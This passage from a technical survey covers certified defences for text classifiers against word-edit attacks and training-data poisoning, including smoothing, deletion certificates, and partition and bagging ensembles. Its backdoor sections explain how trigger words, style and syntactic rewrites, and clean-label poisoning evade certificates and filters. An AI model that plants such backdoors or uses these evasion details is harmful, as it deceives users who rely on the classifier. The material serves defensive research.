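- For deletion, it sets some word vectors to zero.

Using LSTM and BERT classifiers on AG News, Amazon and IMDB, they reported an average certified accuracy of 81.7% across five attacks.

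Huang, Marchant and colleagues dispute that Text-CRS certifies robustness to word edits. They argue that each Text-CRS certificate covers only some of the texts within a given edit distance. A guarantee for one edit must cover every one-edit change, and by their calculation Text-CRS gives no such guarantee for texts longer than two words. Its certificates cover particular operations, measured partly by distances between word vectors. A defender whose threat model limits the number of edits can't use them, and the 81.7% isn't comparable with the deletion results.

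### Matching the deletion rate to the text

A deletion rate of 90% leaves about four words of a 40-word message and 40 words of a 400-word one. The classifier may need more than four words in the first case and far fewer than 40 in the second. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, let the rate rise with length. Their basic rule sets it to

max(p₀, 1 - k / length),

where p₀ is a minimum rate and k is roughly the number of words to keep. With p₀ = 0.9 and k = 23, the rate is 0.90 for a 230-word text and 0.95 for a 460-word text. A 115-word text also gets 0.90, because the minimum prevents the radii of short texts from falling to zero.

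The proof is harder because an attacker who inserts or deletes words also changes the deletion rate. Copies of the clean and attacked texts therefore follow different distributions even after all the edited words have been deleted. To account for this, the algorithm checks every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions that adds up to r edits. For each combination it calculates the lowest vote share the leading label could have and the highest a rival could have, and it stops at the first r where the rival's share could match the leader's. These bounds depend only on the original vote shares, the lengths of the two texts and the number of words they have in common, so the algorithm doesn't need to examine individual edited texts.

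A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and uses the training data to tune how many words to keep for each group. Across Yelp, SpamAssassin, IMDB and LUN, the two versions increased the average certified radius by more than 50% compared with the fixed-rate methods and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. The largest gains were on long texts.

Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues also report that the number of texts covered by the median certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude, which corresponds to only about four or five more edits in the radius. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 words and a review of 230 words, there are more than 11 million ways to replace one word, so each extra edit multiplies the number of covered texts by several million.

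### Smoothing a language model

These methods fine-tune the classifier on damaged texts, which isn't always possible with a rented commercial language model. Without fine-tuning, the model may perform poorly on a review with most of its words hidden. Self-denoising, proposed in 2023, uses the language model to fill in the hidden words before classifying the result.

The masking proof still holds with this extra step as long as the model sees only the masked copy. If a copy hides every word that the attacker replaced, the clean and attacked texts produce the same masked copy. The model then has the same chance of producing any given completion for both texts, and the votes match as before.

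Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) designed *CluCERT* to make this faster and to certify larger radii. The method first uses a language model to rank the words of a text by importance and keeps only the top ones. It hides some of the remaining words at random and fills each gap with a synonym from a dictionary or a list of similar words, which avoids a call to the language model. It then groups the completed copies by meaning and counts the votes only in the largest group.

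The tests used ChatGPT-3.5 on sentiment classification, news topic classification and GSM8K, a set of math word problems. All three methods in the table shortened the texts in the same way.

| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| Self-denoising | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

The figures are average reported radii, measured in replaced words. CluCERT's figures are not certificates, because the way it fills the gaps breaks the masking proof. According to the proof, if a copy hides all the replaced words, the completed copies of the clean and attacked texts are identical. This requires the filler to depend only on the visible words, but CluCERT chooses synonyms of the hidden words. In the paper's example, a text A, B, C, D, E with B and D hidden becomes A, B', C, D', E, where B' and D' are substitutes for B and D.

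If the attacker changes "dull" to "brilliant" and a copy hides that position, the gap might be filled with "boring" in the clean text and "superb" in the attacked text. Every copy of the attacked text therefore contains either the attacker's word or a synonym of it. No copies are certain to be unaffected, so in principle one replacement could shift the entire vote, and 1 - C(L - d, k) / C(L, k) is no longer an upper limit on the shift. Filling the gaps from the visible words alone would make that limit valid again. An overlap bound like SAFER's would also limit the shift, but only for an attacker restricted to a known synonym list.

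Other parts of the procedure would need their own proofs even with a different filler. The masking bound applies to the vote share among all copies, while CluCERT counts votes only in the largest group, and an attack may change which copies belong to that group. Wang and colleagues also replace a worst-case factor with the observed vote share, the same shortcut that RanMASK takes with β. Finally, their radius counts changes to the shortened text, but an attacker edits the full text, where changing one word might also change which other words the language model keeps.

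CluCERT may still be a useful defence. In tests with Vicuna, an open language model, the TextBugger attack succeeded on 29.8% of AG News articles with CluCERT, compared with 34.4% with self-denoising and 47.1% with RanMASK. These figures cover only one attack, and the reported radii are also better read as estimates.

The GSM8K results would have another problem even if the proof were valid. A certificate against any one-word replacement covers changing "five apples" to "six apples". That edit changes the correct answer, so a model that keeps its original answer is wrong. Math problems need a threat model that excludes edits to the quantities.

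### The cost of a certified answer

RanMASK uses 1,000 model calls to choose a label and 5,000 more to certify it. The two deletion methods each use 1,000 and 4,000 for these steps. A spam filter that handles a million messages a day would need five or six billion calls a day. Self-denoising adds another call for each copy to fill in the hidden words, and Wang and colleagues estimate that avoiding those calls makes their method 6.8 times as fast.

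Despite all this computation, the text experiments generally use 95% confidence instead of 99.9%, which allows an average of up to 50 faulty certificates per thousand texts.

Many of the calls are unnecessary for easy texts. With a deletion rate of 90%, a unanimous vote of 100 copies gives a lower bound of 0.970 at 95% confidence, which already certifies six edits. Since six is the maximum at that rate, thousands more copies can't improve the result. More copies help mainly when the vote share is close to the threshold for another edit.

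*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reduces the computation much further by giving up the guarantee for each individual input. It replaces the certificate with a test, called a proxy, that makes only one noisy copy and accepts the input if the model's confidence in the chosen label exceeds a threshold.

To set the threshold, the defender collects n unlabelled inputs, typically a few hundred, and runs the full certificate on each. A false approval occurs when the proxy approves an attacked input whose label has changed. Only inputs that the full certificate doesn't cover can lead to one, so the defender counts the number m of these that the proxy approves. The defender then chooses the lowest threshold at which (m + 1) / (n + 1) stays below a set limit. To keep false approvals at or below 5% of future inputs, the limit has to be lower than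 5%, because an attack can make approval more likely. The smoothing bounds show how large that increase can be.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this reduced the number of model calls per image from 2,000 to 51, with 50 used to choose the label and one to determine whether to approve it. Certified accuracy at a small radius fell from 56.1% to 48.5%. The defender can also run the full certificate whenever the proxy does not approve the label, which recovers the lost coverage but raises the average to 829 calls per image.

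The loss is greater for text. Zargarbashi and colleagues applied the method to the deletion classifier for AG News, using a proxy that covers only inserted words.

| Words inserted | Certified accuracy, full certificate | Certified accuracy, proxy | Share of articles the proxy approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.7% | 66.3% | 70.7% |
| 2 | 75.2% | 43.6% | 45.2% |
| 3 | 60.3% | 23.5% | 23.9% |
| 4 | 38.2% | 10.3% | 10.3% |
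| 5 | 14.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

The proxy's figures carry a weaker guarantee than the others. The guarantee is marginal, meaning it limits the average rate of false approvals over future inputs but doesn't ensure that any particular approval is correct. The 5% limit is also a share of all inputs, including those the proxy refuses. At two insertions, the proxy approves 45.2% of articles, so up to about one approval in nine could be false under the guarantee. At five insertions, it approves only 4.5%, so the guarantee would hold even if every approval were false.

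The rate of false approvals is also an average, so it may exceed 5% for a rare topic and be lower elsewhere. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the proxy where some errors are tolerable, such as auditing large datasets or choosing which inputs to check with the full certificate.

Their guarantee also assumes that the unattacked inputs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. The attacker may alter an input within the stated limits but may not choose which input to start from. A spammer who writes the whole message controls the starting input too, and can keep trying new messages until the proxy wrongly approves one.

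## Which part of a backdoor attack a test-time certificate covers

A test-time certificate is a proof about a finished model and holds regardless of how that model was trained, so a defender can run the interval and voting methods on a classifier trained on poisoned reviews. The resulting certificates bound the effect of an edit on that classifier's answers, but they don't show that training on clean data would have produced the same answers.

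Nor can the defender reuse certificates calculated for a clean classifier. Poisoned data produces different weights, so every radius needs calculating again.

### Four predictions

Two training sets and two versions of a review give four predictions. In this table, a backdoor triggered by "cf" has worked.

| | Original review, x | Review with "cf", x' |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean data, D | F(D, x) = negative | F(D, x') = negative |
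| Trained on poisoned data, D' | F(D', x) = negative | F(D', x') = positive |

The joint guarantee, F(D', x') = F(D, x), compares the bottom-right prediction with the top-left one. A defender under attack has only D' and x', so they can compute only the bottom-right prediction, and any proof has to start from it.

Suppose the defender runs a test-time certificate on the received review and gets a radius of 2. The poisoned classifier then gives the same label to every text within two word edits of x'. Removing "cf" takes one edit, so the original review is one of those texts and F(D', x') = F(D', x). The defender doesn't need to know which word is the trigger, or whether there is one.

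These two labels differ in the table, so no sound method could return a radius of 1 or more for this review. A defender who acts only on answers with a radius of at least 1 would hold the review for checking.

Smoothing can also restore the right label. At a deletion rate of 90%, nine out of ten copies of the triggered review lose "cf". If the poisoned model labels 95% of the original review's copies "negative", it also labels at least 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the triggered review's copies "negative", even if "cf" turns every copy that still contains it "positive". By the deletion formulas, a share of 85.5% certifies four edits of any kind, or 11 if the attacker can only insert words, so either radius covers the one-word trigger.

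*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) makes the same argument for images. Some backdoors act like universal adversarial perturbations, where one small change makes a model misclassify many inputs. A model certified against small changes also withstands those backdoors. The argument fails for semantic backdoors, whose trigger is a feature that an input may already have.

For example, an attacker might poison the data so that any review naming a certain director is classified as positive. A scathing review that already names the director needs no editing to trigger the attack, so x and x' are the same text. The test-time equation then holds trivially, but the label is still wrong. The poisoning changed the prediction from F(D, x) to F(D', x), and a test-time certificate does not compare those two.

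Smoothing can add to that damage. The defender trains the classifier on reviews with 90% of the words deleted, so nine out of ten copies of a mislabelled poisoned review lose "cf" but keep the false label. From these copies, the classifier learns to link ordinary negative words with "positive", which weakens the backdoor but may lower accuracy on clean reviews.

### What a training certificate adds

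A training certificate fixes the text and varies the training data. Calculated at the triggered text x', it proves that F(D', x') = F(D, x') for every clean dataset D within the stated limits. The model trained on the poisoned dataset D' therefore gives the same output for the triggered text as a model trained on D would. *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (2022) uses this definition, in which the test input for a backdoor attack already contains the trigger.

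A clean model has not learned to associate a nonsense word such as "cf" with praise, so it will usually ignore the word. But the certificate does not prove that it will, and some triggers can cause errors even in a model that nobody has poisoned.

Changes of style are an example. In *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi and colleagues rewrote film-review sentences in styles such as Shakespeare, song lyrics and tweets, with up to 50 attempts per sentence. At least one attempt fooled an ordinary BERT classifier for 91% of the sentences, compared with 53% when they changed the sentence structure instead. Human annotators judged that only about half of the successful style rewrites kept the original sentiment, so some of the changed answers may have been correct. A backdoor attacker using one fixed style without searching would probably fool a clean model less often. Even so, a clean model's answer to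 a rewritten review is a much weaker standard than its answer to the original.

### Why the two certificates do not chain

Suppose the defender obtains both certificates at x'. The test-time certificate proves that F(D', x') = F(D', x), and the training certificate proves that F(D', x') = F(D, x'). Three of the four predictions are therefore equal, but the fourth, F(D, x), could still differ.

Suppose an attacker changes a film review from "a waste of two hours" to "a wonderful waste of two hours". A clean model labels the original "negative" but wrongly labels the edited version "positive". The attacker has also mislabelled so many training reviews containing "waste" that the poisoned model labels both versions "positive". Both certificates can be valid even though the attacker has changed the review's predicted label from "negative" to "positive".

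Either of two certificates would close the gap. A training certificate at x would prove that F(D', x) = F(D, x), and a test-time certificate for the clean model would prove that F(D, x') = F(D, x). The defender has neither x nor the clean model, so either the training certificate must hold for every text that could be the original, or the test-time certificate must hold for every model that clean data could have produced.

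Checking every possible original is feasible only for small attacks. If the attacker can only insert words, a received text of 20 words has at most 20 possible originals if one word was inserted, and about 138,000 if up to seven were. Each original needs a training certificate, and all the labels must agree. If the attacker can replace words from a vocabulary of 50,000, a single replacement gives about a million possible originals. PECAN, a method for groups of models trained on separate parts of the data, avoids checking each original by certifying every model against text edits before counting their votes.

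Randomized methods can avoid the list too, because their bounds on the vote shift hold for any text and any model. Suppose the defender randomizes both the training and the input. At a deletion rate of 90%, a one-word trigger can shift the vote share by at most 0.10. Suppose the training method limits the shift from the permitted poisoning to 0.20. A vote share of 0.75 would then remain a majority after either change alone, falling to no less than 0.65 with the trigger or 0.55 with the poisoning. Both together could reduce it to 0.45, so the defender would have a valid certificate for each half of the attack but no guarantee against the whole. A vote share above 0.80 would guarantee a majority against both.

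*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) certifies the joint guarantee with a tighter numerical calculation than this simple sum of shifts, and tests it on images. It also notes that several earlier definitions of backdoor robustness do not cover joint changes to training and test data. Anyone judging a published backdoor certificate therefore needs to check which two predictions it compares.

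### Counting the edits in real triggers

A test-time certificate neutralizes a trigger only if the certified radius is at least the number of edits that separate the triggered text from the original. The table counts these edits in examples printed in the attack papers, ignoring capitals and punctuation and treating a contraction such as "doesn't" as one word.

The last two columns use the radii from the "cf" example, which assume a deletion rate of 90% and a vote share of 85.5% on the received text.

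| Trigger | Example | Word edits | Within 4 edits of any kind? | Within 11 insertions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | "devoid of merit" → "devoid of screenplay merit" | 1 | yes | yes |
| Short sentence | adds "I watched this movie" | 4 | yes | yes |
| Longer sentence | adds "I watched this 3D movie last weekend" | 7 | no | yes |
| Structure | "It doesn't matter that the film is less than 90 minutes", with everything from "that" onwards moved to the front | 6 | no | no |
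| Structure | "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer", turned round to begin "When you see a child suffer" and end with "there is no pleasure" | 10 | no | no |
| Style | "The jabs it employs are short, carefully placed and dead-center" → "The jab is short, carefully placed and precise" | 5 | no | no |

The "screenplay" example comes from Omar, whose survey reports that this one word changed a review's classification from 91% negative to 95% positive. The structural rewrites are from *Hidden Killer*, by Qi and colleagues. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes their pattern as a subordinate clause, a comma, a noun phrase, a verb phrase and a full stop. Only 0.01% of the training sentences in SST-2 had this structure, so the classifier could easily learn it as a signal.

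Moving a phrase takes many word edits because each moved word counts as one deletion and one insertion. The sentence about the 90-minute film keeps all its words but needs six edits. The number of edits varies more for style rewrites. In the biblical style, "It's a stunning lyrical work" became "This is a mighty work of the lord", and rewriting the full ten-word sentence took 12 edits.

SST-2 sentences average 19 words, so 20 words is a realistic length for testing these radii. A radius of 4 is optimistic at that length, because a copy with 90% of the words deleted has only two words left on average. The best median radius that Zeng and colleagues reported for SST-2 with masking was two words, and their method tends to overstate the radius. A radius of two covers the trigger "cf" but not a four-word sentence or the phrase trigger in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*,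 which is also four words long.

Longer triggers can also help the attacker by reducing the correct label's vote share before the defender calculates the certificate. Suppose any one word of a four-word trigger makes the model label a copy "positive". All four words disappear from 65.6% of the copies, and if 95% of those are labeled "negative", that label gets 62.3% of the vote. The result is still correct, but the certificate now covers only one edit of any kind, or two insertions. With a seven-word trigger, the share falls to 45.4% and the result changes to "positive". The "yes" entries for inserted sentences therefore depend on fragments of the trigger having little effect on the poisoned model.

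Deleting more words doesn't solve this. At a deletion rate of 95%, about 36% of the copies of a 20-word text are empty, and all empty copies get the same label, whatever the original text was. If that label is "positive", the correct label for a negative review can get at most 64% of the votes, so the review's certified radius against edits of any kind is at most 2.

Longer texts don't necessarily help either, because attackers can lengthen the trigger. In both of their papers, Qi and colleagues inserted one rare word into SST-2 sentences but five into AG News articles. Huang, Marchant and colleagues found a median certified radius of two edits for AG News with word deletion.

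Practical defences also work better against insertions than against rewrites. The ONION filter uses a language model to find and delete words that look out of place. In tests by Qi and colleagues, it lowered the attack success rate by an average of 67 percentage points for inserted words and 45 for inserted sentences, but by less than one point for style triggers, which rewrite the sentence and leave no single suspicious word to remove.

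Qi and colleagues also tried paraphrasing the input to remove a structural trigger. Translating each sentence into Chinese and back left the attack success rate against BERT at 92%. Rewriting every sentence in one common structure lowered the rate to 62% but also reduced accuracy on clean sentences by almost 12 percentage points.

### Obstacles of principle and of engineering

Better methods could close some of the gaps between test-time certificates and the joint guarantee, but other gaps follow from what the certificate is supposed to prove.

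Large rewrites are a fundamental problem for any certificate that counts word edits. The rewrite about the suffering child takes ten edits, but ten edits can also turn the original nine-word sentence into any other sentence of up to ten words, including "This is the best film I have ever seen". A classifier with a radius of 10 would have to give all of these sentences the same label, which makes it useless for judging sentiment. To cover such a trigger, a certificate needs a threat model that includes the rewrite but not every other text at the same distance. This is fairly simple for changes of word order, because the method can ignore order. A change of style is much harder to define, because no list contains every sentence that means the same as the original.

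The choice of noise is an engineering problem. RAB, a certificate against backdoors in images, adds Gaussian noise to the pixels. An image trigger changes the values of some pixels but not their number, so its size can be measured as a distance. The nearest equivalent for text is to add noise to the word vectors. Pei and colleagues point out that this gives no guarantee against inserted words, because the noise can hide a small change to an existing vector but not an added one. Random deletion already handles insertions at test time, so this obstacle applies to Gaussian noise, not to smoothing in general.

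Some training certificates limit how many examples the attacker may change, and real attacks can easily exceed that limit. HSOL, a dataset for detecting toxic language, has 5,823 training texts. Pei and colleagues count 58 poisoned texts at a poisoning rate of 1%, and at 10%, a common rate in experiments, there would be 582. Qi and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training data in their attack on BERT with structural triggers, almost 1,400 sentences in the case of SST-2. A method can tolerate far more poisoned examples if it instead limits the number of words in the trigger.

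If a classifier has learned what a rare word means from 50 reviews, its answers about that word depend on those reviews. An attacker who can change any 50 examples in any way can therefore reverse what it learned. Whatever the method, a certificate against that attacker is possible only if the classifier largely ignores evidence that appears in so few examples. Certificates against hundreds of arbitrary changes can work for widespread patterns, such as the sentiment of "dull", but not for rare ones.

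A training certificate also cannot, even in principle, cover tampering outside the training data. It compares the results of training on two datasets and assumes that the training procedure F is the same for both. The attack in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* changes the code that calculates the training loss and creates poisoned examples while the model trains. The dataset stays clean, so D' equals D and there is no change in the data for the certificate to cover. The style attack by Qi and colleagues also alters training, by making the model learn to recognize poisoned sentences. Without this alteration, its success rate against BERT on SST-2 fell only from 94.7% to 92.2%. A training certificate could in principle cover this version, which poisons only the data.

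Pretraining data raises a similar problem for anyone who starts from a downloaded model. Sheng and colleagues note that many users do so because they lack the data and computing power to train their own. These users can certify fine-tuning, but the proof takes the downloaded weights as given. If the weights already contain a backdoor, the certificate compares one backdoored model with another. Without the pretraining data or reliable information about how the developer used it, users cannot prove what clean pretraining would have produced. The original developers may have the data and control the training, so their main obstacle is cost.

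## Certifying training by splitting the examples among many models

A defender can limit the damage from poisoned examples by training many models on separate parts of the data and having the models vote. Each poisoned example reaches only one model, so an attacker needs many of them to overturn a clear majority. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) turns this idea into a certificate against an attacker who may add or remove any training examples, up to a fixed number. The proof doesn't depend on how the models work internally, so they can be neural networks of any design.

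### One example, one vote

The method runs each training example through a hash function, a fixed rule that turns the example's content into a number. The remainder after dividing that number by N determines which of N parts the example goes into. The defender trains one model on each part, and all N models vote on every new text.

The defender uses a hash because the part an example is assigned to must not depend on the rest of the dataset. If the defender assigned reviews to parts in order, an attacker who inserted one review at the top of the list would move every later review to a different part and change every model.

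Suppose 101 models vote on a review, 80 for "negative" and 21 for "positive". Each review that the attacker adds changes only one part of the training data, so it can change at most one model's vote and reduce the lead by two. After 29 poisoned reviews, the worst possible result is 51 to 50, and "negative" still wins. In general, the leading label still wins after k poisoned examples if its lead was at least 2k + 1 votes. If the lead was exactly 2k, the vote may end in a tie, so the label is guaranteed to win only if the tie-breaking rule favours it.

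The certificate is deterministic. To make training repeatable, Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed. They use a different seed for each part so that the models are less likely to make the same mistakes.

Adding or removing an example counts as one change. Altering an example counts as two, because the new version may hash to a different part, in which case one model loses the original and another gains the altered copy. The 80-to-21 vote therefore tolerates 29 added reviews but only 14 altered ones. A clean-label attacker who inserts "cf" into positive reviews already in the dataset is altering examples, so each edited review counts as two changes.

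The poisoned examples can contain any trigger. A review rewritten in biblical style counts as one poisoned example, just as a review containing "cf" does, so it does not matter here that style and structure triggers take too many edits for test-time certificates to cover. But the certificate covers only changes to the training data, and every model still receives the trigger in x'. Wang and Feizi (2023) note in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that the certificate protects against backdoors assuming that the trigger alone would not fool models trained on clean data.

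Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column gives the largest number of added or removed images at which certified accuracy is still at least 50%.

| Dataset | Training images | Models | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes certified for half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
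| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

More models allow a larger lead in the vote, but each one trains on less data. Digits are easy enough to classify that models trained on 20 images each, though right only half the time, still vote with 93% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 models to 250 weakens the models so much that the certificate shrinks. Even with 50 models, it covers only nine changes, or 0.018% of the training set.

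Splitting the data need not make training slower. The computation in most networks grows with the square of their width, so Wang and Feizi divided the width by the square root of the number of models. On 1.28 million reduced-size ImageNet photographs, 16 narrow models took 2.9 hours to train in total, compared with 5.3 hours for a single wide one. Classifying the 50,000 test images took longer, at 119 seconds for the narrow models and 15 for the wide one. Even a unanimous vote of 16 models certifies a prediction against at most eight changes among the 1.28 million training images.

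### Letting models share examples

Bagging is an older way of building an ensemble, originally meant to improve accuracy. Each model trains on its own random sample of the data, so one example may appear in several samples or in none. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved that bagging also limits the effect of poison. The argument resembles the one for hiding words, with training examples in place of words. If the attacker alters r of n examples and each model draws s examples at random, a sample avoids all the altered ones with probability (1 - r/n)^s. The attacker can therefore shift the vote share by at most

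1 - (1 - r/n)^s.

On MNIST, with 100 altered images and 100 draws per model, the shift is at most 15.4 percentage points. The leading label could lose that much and the runner-up could gain it, so a lead of 31 points is enough. With 1,000 models, certified accuracy in this setting was 91.1%.

Whether bagging beats partitioning depends partly on how the attacker works, because an altered example counts as one change under bagging but two under partitioning. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) report in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* that 1,200 partition models certify 92.1% of MNIST images against 100 changes and 86.5% against 200. Partitioning therefore does slightly better than bagging if the attacker adds 100 images, but worse if the attacker alters 100. Partitioning's lead is larger on CIFAR-10, where it certifies more than 46% of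 images against ten insertions, while the bagging methods certify less than 40%.

Bagging certificates are also probabilistic, because the defender trains 1,000 models instead of one for every possible sample of the training data. Training new models for each prediction would take too much computation, so the defender reuses the same ones. The stated error rate therefore holds only for a test set of fixed size, and the chance of a faulty certificate grows as a deployed system answers more queries.

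*On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) replaces the random draws with a hash, which controls how many models any one example can reach. It also certifies a whole test set at once, by calculating how many predictions a single poisoned dataset could change. This is closer to a real backdoor attack, because the attacker poisons the data only once, while ordinary certified accuracy lets the attacker choose new poison for every test input. The difference can be small, though. When Wang, Levine and Feizi made a similar correction for 50 partition models on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy against one change rose from 67.9% to 68.8%.

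Finite aggregation keeps the certificate deterministic while letting the models' training data overlap. It hashes the examples into N × d small parts and gives each part to d of N × d models, so each model still trains on 1/N of the data on average, and each example goes to 1/N of the models.

The improved certificate accounts for how those d models already vote. The partition certificate assumes that every poisoned example turns a vote for the leading label into a vote for its rival. Suppose four models share a part, and three vote for the leading label, "negative", while one votes for its rival, "positive". Poison in that part can move only three votes to the rival, so the lead, as a share of all votes, falls by at most 1.5/N instead of 2/N. For k poisoned examples, the improved certificate adds up the k largest such reductions, one per part.

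With N = 50 and d = 32, this raised the share of CIFAR-10 images certified against ten changes from 46.4% to 50.3%, but required training 1,600 models instead of 50. The largest gains on MNIST and GTSRB were 3.1 and 4.8 percentage points, also with d = 32.

### Fifty texts per model

Text backdoors usually poison far more than a few hundredths of a percent of the data. In HSOL, the toxic-language dataset, poisoning 1% of the 5,823 training texts means 58 changes. Certifying a prediction against that many changes requires at least 117 models, even if they all agree on the prediction, and each model then trains on only about 50 texts.

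| Share poisoned | Poisoned texts | Models needed for a unanimous vote to survive | Texts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6 | 13 | 448 |
| 1% | 58 | 117 | 50 |
| 10% | 582 | 1,165 | 5 |

A larger dataset helps against an attacker who can poison only a fixed number of texts, but not against one who poisons a fixed share of them. If a share p is poisoned, the number of models has to grow in proportion to the dataset, so each model gets about 1/(2p) texts regardless of the dataset's size. For example, if 1% of the 108,000 training articles in AG's News are poisoned, the defender needs 2,161 models, and each gets about 50 articles.

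Pei and colleagues tested partitioning and bagging on text, using a mixed-label attack with a one-word trigger. With 1% of the data poisoned, certified accuracy on HSOL was 12.4% for partitioning and 5.2% for bagging. On SST-2 and AG's News, it was zero for both methods. With 10% poisoned, it was zero for both methods on all three datasets.

The model counts help explain these results. For HSOL, Pei and colleagues trained 200 partition models on about 29 texts each, and at least 158 of them (79%) had to agree before a certificate could cover 58 changes. Bagging used 1,000 models with samples of 10, 20 or 30 texts. With 20 texts per sample, the attacker can shift the vote share by 18 percentage points, so the leading label needs just over 68% of the votes. That threshold is lower than for partitioning, but each model is trained on even less text.

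Even the 12.4% depends on a generous count, in which Pei and colleagues treat 58 poisoned texts as 58 changes. Under Levine and Feizi's theorem, altering a text already in the dataset counts as two changes, so 58 altered texts make 116, and 200 models can never certify more than 100. The figure therefore applies to an attacker who adds 58 new texts, or whose altered texts stay in their original parts. Neither baseline covers the trigger in the test input.

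Computing time was another drawback. On three graphics processors, the partition models took 12.8 minutes for HSOL and 7.1 hours for AG's News, while bagging took 1.5 hours and 2.8 hours, respectively. Pei and colleagues' own method splits the words of each text among a few models, so the number of models does not depend on the number of poisoned texts.

A defender who splits the examples may be unable to avoid this trade-off. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate answers require m clean examples, no defence trained on n examples can withstand more than roughly n/m poisoned ones. If that is true, and the partitioned models need as few examples as any method can, partitioning is within a constant factor of the best possible certificate. The main way to certify more would then be to use models that need fewer examples.

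Pretraining may help, since a model already trained on the language needs fewer labelled texts. Jia, Cao and Gong found that starting from pretrained models significantly raised bagging's certified accuracy on images. *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* also combines pretraining with bagging. The certificate then treats the pretrained weights as fixed.

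### Votes that stop attacks without a certificate

Partition voting can block a text backdoor even when it certifies little. Gupta and Krishna (2023), in *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, tested this against two attacks triggered by a rare nonsense word ("cf" for SST-2). One attack flipped labels and, with fewer than 300 poisoned examples, succeeded every time against an undefended BERT classifier.

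The other was a clean-label attack they designed themselves. An ordinary clean-label attack on SST-2 needed close to 3,000 poisoned sentences, because a positive sentence already contains words that explain its label and the model can learn the label without relying on the trigger "cf". Gupta and Krishna first changed words so that an existing classifier misclassified the sentence. In their example, changing "extravagant confidence" to "extreme confidence" switched the classifier's answer from positive to negative. They then added "cf" and kept the correct label, "positive". Because the other words were now weaker evidence for the label, the trigger became the easiest way to predict it. This cut the number of poisoned examples needed to as little as a fifth.

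The table shows the results on SST-2.

| Defence | Accuracy, label-flipping attack | Attack success rate | Accuracy, clean-label attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 100.0% | 95.3% | 100.0% |
| 5 models | 94.0% | 76.2% | 93.5% | 77.1% |
| 100 models | 87.8% | 16.8% | 87.9% | 16.9% |

With 100 models, a variant called S-DPA, which takes less computation to run, lowered the success rates of the two attacks to 13.6% and 13.3%. These figures cover only those two attacks, and an attacker who knew about the partition could choose poisoned texts that spread evenly over the parts. A vote of 100 models can certify at most 50 insertions. The version of SST-2 used here had 60,614 training examples, many more than the version Pei and colleagues used, so each of the 100 models still had about 600. Even so, the defence lowered accuracy by more than seven percentage points.

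### Using fewer models by looking inside them

All these certificates assume the worst case, in which one poisoned example is enough to change a model's vote. If the model was trained on thousands of examples, it usually takes more than one. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, use this in a method called EnsembleCert, which covers attackers who change training labels but not the examples themselves.

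Levine and Feizi had already adapted partitioning to this narrower attack. The attacker cannot change the examples, so every model can first learn general features from all of them without their labels, then train on the labels in its own part. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, the vote was 89.0% accurate and certified half the test images against 392 flipped labels. Without the first step, 1,000 models reached only 44.5% accuracy.

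EnsembleCert also calculates, for each model and each rival label, the smallest number of training labels an attacker must flip to change that model's vote to the rival label. Suppose nine models vote eight to one for "negative". The attacker has to change four of the eight votes, so the ordinary certificate covers three flips. If the four easiest models to change need 12, 15, 20 and 22 flips, the smallest successful attack takes 69 flips, and EnsembleCert's certificate covers 68. With more than two labels, finding the smallest attack is a version of the knapsack problem, which Mohgaonkar and colleagues solve in polynomial time.

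On CIFAR-10, ten models certified in this way withstood up to 26.5% more label flips at the median than 1,000 models under the ordinary certificate. Needing fewer models would matter a great deal for text, because a defender who split HSOL into ten parts could give each model 582 texts instead of five or six.

The method does not yet offer that saving against backdoors, because inserting "cf" changes the text as well as the label, which is outside the threat model. The main results also concern infinitely wide neural networks, whose training is mathematically equivalent to a simpler procedure that allows the number of flips to be calculated exactly. For ordinary networks, Mohgaonkar and colleagues must use an existing method that bounds how far training can move the weights. They describe its guarantees as overly loose, and researchers have tested it only on small networks.

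### Certifying every model against the trigger

To cover both the poisoned training data and the trigger in a backdoor attack, the defender can combine the vote with a test-time certificate. *PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) partitions the data as before, but also runs a test-time certificate on every model for the input text. Any existing certificate works if it covers the trigger.

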